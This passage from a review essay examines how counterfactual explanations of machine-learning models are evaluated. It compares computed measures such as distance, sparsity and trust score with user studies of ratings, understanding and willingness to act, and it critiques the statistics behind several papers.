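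Nobody seems to have repeated Kuhl and colleagues' original comparison. A more informative version would use a familiar subject, such as feeding dairy cows, with data in which some diets are common and others never occur. Players could see counterfactuals that varied in both closeness and typicality but always made the same number of changes. In a similar test with images, participants could see either small edits made by an algorithm or larger ones made by other people, and then predict the network's next mistakes.

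## Whether computed scores match people's judgements

Few experiments compare two kinds of counterfactual on people. The Dublin group surveyed 100 counterfactual methods in 2021 and reported that only 21 per cent had been tested on users, and only 7 per cent had been compared with another method in a user study. The group also reported that 25 of the 100 method papers included a user test. The 21 per cent and the 25 probably refer to the same papers, because the group looked at 117 papers in all, and 25 is 21 per cent of 117. The share of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew, and many of the studies had few participants or poor statistics.

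Most designers relied on computed scores instead, often for the same property that their programs were built to produce. The Dublin group noted that this is circular. It also makes comparisons unfair, because a program that minimises L1 distance will score better on L1 distance than one that aims for plausibility, whatever people think of their explanations. Scoring both programs on a measure that neither optimises would be fairer, but it wouldn't show whether that measure is related to how good an explanation is.

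### Four proposed benchmarks

The group nevertheless recommended four computed measures for comparing methods while user studies caught up:

- **Distance** from query to counterfactual, in both L1 and L2.
- **Sparsity levels**, meaning how many counterfactuals change one feature, how many change two, and so on up to five. A method that mostly changes more than four features in a table "may be suspect".
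- **Coverage**, the share of queries that get a good counterfactual, along with a local outlier factor to catch bad ones.
- **Relative distance**, here the average distance of the generated counterfactuals divided by that of the nearest unlike neighbours.

Some of these measures overlap. On any one dataset, relative distance uses the same divisor for every method, so it ranks methods exactly as average distance does. It is useful mainly for comparing results across datasets. If a good counterfactual is one with at most two changes, coverage largely repeats the first two sparsity levels. The group proposed no measure of whether a counterfactual changes the right features, because researchers had not agreed on which features those are.

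Benchmarks still use such measures. *RecourseBench* (2026) compares methods for recourse, which is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. It rates sparse advice as better on the grounds that changing fewer features is "cognitively and operationally simpler", but warns that no single measure is enough.

### Seven measures and 167 people

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether computed scores match people's ratings. They trained models to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method and chose 85 that represented the range of computed scores. Each of 167 online participants rated 12 of them, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

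Participants answered five questions for each explanation: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were so closely related that Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score, although the first question is about the model rather than the explanation.

They compared the ratings with seven computed measures:

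- the number of changed features;
- the L1 distance from the query;
- the average distance to the five nearest training cases;
- "diversity", here meaning how unrelated the changed features are to one another;
- the "oracle score", which is high when two different models both confidently put the counterfactual in its new class;
- the "trust score", which is high when the counterfactual is much nearer to training cases of its new class than to those of any other (it does not measure anyone's trust);
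- "completeness", or how much of the importance of the model's five most important features belongs to features that the counterfactual changes.

When they pooled all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.31, p = .004). It accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. Within the three datasets, the patterns were quite different:

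| Dataset | Explanations | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Changed features, distance, distance to training cases and diversity: −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness: 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and fuller explanations for obesity, but they may have read the ratings backwards. Their paper gives the rating scale as 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and does not mention reversing it. If they used the numbers as printed, lower ratings are better, and the negative correlations mean that people gave better ratings to mushroom explanations with more changes. Explanations with higher trust scores would have received worse ratings.

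The average ratings suggest that the answers follow the printed scale. Understandability has the lowest average, at 1.87, while the other four questions average between 2.12 and 2.20. On the printed scale, people mostly approved of the explanations and found them especially easy to understand, which is believable for short tables with the changes highlighted. On a reversed scale, people would have disapproved on every question, most of all on understandability. Still, the researchers could have reversed the answers only for the correlations, so the direction of the correlations remains unclear. If they did not reverse them, the mushroom result fits the Ulm studies, in which people did not favour the sparsest explanations.

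The direction does not affect the other main findings, that the correlations were mostly weak and varied between datasets.

### Combining the measures

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether several measures together could match people's ratings even if none did alone. They tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven measures with five types of statistical model. They checked each model's predictions on explanations it had not learned from, using a version of R². A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average rating scores about 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

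Most of the results were negative. Linear regression averaged −1.25, and the best type of model, the random forest, averaged −0.47. In the example they report in detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination of measures used three and reached 0.33, and adding more made the predictions worse. The 0.33 is probably an overestimate, because it is the highest of 127 attempts.

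They take this as evidence that the measures do not complement one another, but the samples were too small to show that. With 25 explanations and a fifth held back for testing, each model was trained on only 20. Under standard assumptions, a linear regression that estimates seven effects from 20 cases makes squared errors about 64 per cent larger than it would if the true effects were known and only the average had to be estimated. So even if the seven measures really accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in ratings, the regression would score below zero, because its squared errors would be about 0.7 × 1.64 = 1.15 times those from guessing the average.

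Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that, within each dataset, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more but could easily have missed smaller ones. They reasonably argue that a measure good enough to replace human ratings should correlate strongly with them. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that none of these measures can replace human ratings, but not that the measures are unrelated to what people value.

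Using a single generation method also limits the conclusion. Researchers mostly use computed scores to compare different methods, whose counterfactuals can differ far more than those of one method. The study also left out half or more of the test cases in each dataset because the prototype method found no valid counterfactual for them. A measure that fails to rank 30 fairly similar explanations of mushrooms might still separate good methods from very bad ones.

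### Accepting an explanation and acting on it

People may also want different things from a counterfactual depending on how they plan to use it. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for one, submitted 16 facts about themselves, and were all rejected two weeks later. Each then saw five plans for getting approved, based on other people's profiles. They rated each plan from 1 to 7 on how reasonable it was as an explanation of the rejection and on how willing they would be to carry it out.

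Neither the number of changes nor the L1 distance was significantly related to how reasonable people found the explanation. Both were related to willingness to act, which was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. Some participants did not believe that a tiny difference could have decided their application. One, whose plan was to go from junior college to university, wrote "That's it?" Others found a long list of changes a convincing account of how far they fell short.

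Anyone who doubted that two more hours of teleworking would have changed the result was right. The imaginary lender rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and every applicant had asked for a third. The researchers left income out of the plans to make participants consider other features, so the plans never mentioned the reason for the rejections. People might have been readier to accept small changes if the explanations had been true.

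A distance that reflects each person's own circumstances predicts their choices better. In Choudhury and colleagues' first study, where people chose the closer of two loan suggestions about 64 per cent of the time, the other suggestion was always closer under a second distance, for which the researchers had guessed how hard each feature is to change. Those guesses were worse than treating all features alike. In a second study, they estimated the difficulties separately for each of 41 people. The distance was

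d(x, x′) = Σₖ wₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

where wₖ is larger for features that this person finds harder to change. They estimated the weights from 25 choices per person. In a later session, participants chose between a suggestion that was closer by their own weights and one that was closer without weights, and they picked the first 80 per cent of the time.

Participants also limited the changes they would consider. One would not consider raising their income by more than 20 per cent, because that would take a new job. When the researchers offered rounded figures instead of exact ones, such as an income of $5,500 rather than $5,257.29, people chose them only half the time. The participants were a small group, recruited partly through student mailing lists, and they were choosing between loan suggestions. Their choices show which advice they would rather follow, but not which explanation tells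 them more about the lender's model.

Eoin Kenny, who co-wrote the 2021 survey, has since tested ways to score the effort that a change requires. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, found that the best scoring methods also learn from comparisons between pairs of options, but that they perform best only when language models supply many additional comparisons. Whether their scores match people's judgements therefore depends partly on whether the language models' comparisons match them.

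### What satisfied people have in common

A research group at the University of Tartu in Estonia asked people about more qualities of an explanation. Domnich, Välja and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), wrote 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual programs, some of them deliberately bad. In one, a divorced woman of 31 with a high-school education works 20 hours a week, and would earn an above-average salary if she had a bachelor's degree. The group had 206 people rate every scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and excluded ten of them for careless answers. Understandability had the highest average, at 4.8 out of 6. (In Liedeker and colleagues' study, it was also the best-rated quality if the scale is as printed.)

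In a second paper, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used the seven qualities to predict satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility, or whether the changes are realistic and practical, and trust, which here means believing that the changes would bring about the desired outcome. When the other ratings stayed the same, one extra point on either went with about 0.36 of a point more satisfaction. Completeness, or whether the explanation is sufficient, came next at 0.17. Together, the seven qualities accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 58 per cent when feasibility and trust were left out.

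The wording of the questions explains some of this. To measure satisfaction, the researchers asked whether the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". Someone who thinks the changes are realistic and would work has nearly answered that question already. Feasibility might have mattered less if the researchers had asked whether the explanation helped people understand the model. People also gave all eight ratings together, so their general impression of a scenario probably influenced every rating.

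Domnich and colleagues also found that complexity was largely independent of the other qualities, and suggest that more detail need not reduce satisfaction. But the complexity scale ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with the ideal at 0. If people dislike both extremes, the two effects cancel out, and a linear analysis shows little relationship between complexity and satisfaction. The raw ratings fit this pattern, as satisfied people mostly gave complexity scores near 0 and dissatisfied people gave more extreme ones.

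None of the seven qualities is a computed score, so knowing that people like feasible explanations helps a program's designer only if the program can identify which changes are feasible.

### Satisfaction without understanding

Warren and colleagues' breathalyser experiment suggested that people can be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them little. Domnich and colleagues describe related results from other studies. Van der Waa and colleagues found that counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust without significantly improving people's predictions. Wang and Yin, by contrast, found that counterfactuals helped people predict a model's decisions but did not reliably increase their confidence or trust in it. Zemla and colleagues found that people preferred explanations of everyday events that cited several causes, even when some of the added causes were false.

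Studies of understanding must therefore measure what people can do. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with help from an AI model. One group saw no explanations, and another saw how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction. A third saw ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value for each changed feature. A fourth saw counterfactuals that give intervals instead, for example that the model would have valued a house €50,000 lower if its living area had been between 90 and 100 square metres (the areas are invented).

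The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants saw each house, the model's prediction and the explanation, then estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those without explanations. Those with single-point counterfactuals did not (p = .079).
2. Participants saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either.
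3. Participants chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The single-point group showed no significant difference.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but they found no significant difference between the types of explanation. In the first part of their experiment, the estimated benefit on their standardised scale was about 0.16 for intervals and 0.12 for single points. The benefit was statistically significant for intervals and narrowly missed significance for single points, which does not show that intervals work better. Intervals could well be more useful, because a single point just over the decision boundary doesn't show how far beyond it the prediction stays the same.

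Their measures also capture different things. They describe the first part as a test of how well people understood the model, but participants could see the model's prediction and could improve their own estimates by moving closer to it. The second part tests understanding better because participants had to predict the model's output themselves, and no explanation helped significantly there. Choosing the model in the third part shows reliance on it. That was usually wise because participants tended to make larger errors on their own, but people can rely on a model without understanding it.

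Liedeker and colleagues compared computed scores with ratings, but satisfaction and understanding can differ, so a score that does not predict ratings might still predict learning. In the alien game, players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended with larger packs, although they rated the feedback no more highly than the other group. Nobody in Liedeker and colleagues' study had to predict what the model would do next, so the study does not show whether closeness or sparsity helps people make such predictions.

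### Language models as raters

A language model might match people's ratings even if formulas do not. Domnich and colleagues sorted the average rating for each scenario and quality into low, medium or high, and asked several models to predict the resulting 240 ratings. GPT-4 got 63 per cent right without training on the ratings. After training, the best results were 85 per cent when the model had seen other ratings of the same scenarios, and 81 per cent when the scenarios were new. Testing on new scenarios is fairer, because the different ratings of one scenario tend to be similar.

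That test used only six scenarios. The trained model was always right about understandability, but this was easy because no scenario had an average rating below 3.9 out of 6. It was right only half the time about trust and two-thirds of the time about feasibility, the two qualities most closely tied to satisfaction.

These models are now old. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used newer ones in place of people in five kinds of study, including a version of Tominaga and colleagues'. GPT-5 mini's average rank correlation over the five was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. For recourse, it was 0.50, but this measures how consistently the model's simulated willingness to act fell as the L1 distance grew. The result shows that the model's answers reflected people's general reluctance to make large changes, but it doesn't show that the model could predict what a particular applicant would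 be willing to do.

Replacing a formula with a language model could also bring back the circularity. Domnich and colleagues warn that designers might optimise their explanations for the model, which could raise the scores without making the explanations more useful to people.

### What formulas are good for

The most obvious advantage of computed scores is that they save time. The Tartu participants each took 42 minutes on average to rate 30 explanations, or about 144 hours in total. When Brughmans and colleagues compared ten methods on 200 queries from each of 40 datasets, they had up to 80,000 counterfactuals to score for each model. At the Tartu participants' pace, rating them all once would take almost 1,900 hours.

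A formula also gives the same counterfactual the same score every time, whereas Liedeker and colleagues' participants often disagreed with one another. A designer can therefore use computed scores to check whether a change to a program has made its counterfactuals more distant or less sparse, even if nobody knows how much people care about those differences.

Formulas can also detect failures that people might miss. A program can easily check whether a counterfactual really changes the model's decision, and whether it contains an impossible value such as a grade-point average of −1.6. People who see only the explanation cannot tell whether the decision would change. One of Tominaga and colleagues' participants received a plan with ten changes, including a promotion from ordinary employee to company president, and rated it 7 out of 7 as an explanation, although the lender's rule used only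 the loan and the applicant's income. Researchers need the computed check even when they have ratings, because a highly rated explanation can still be false.

Designers can therefore use formulas to discard the failures and ask people about a sample of the rest. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they would need about 89 explanations per dataset to detect a fairly modest relationship between the seven measures and people's ratings, accounting for 15 per cent of the variation. If 24 people rated each of the 89 explanations at the pace of the study's own participants, the ratings would take about 45 hours of participants' time. The time needed is a good reason not to have people rate 80,000 counterfactuals, but it hardly explains why three-quarters of the method papers in the 2021 survey had no user test.
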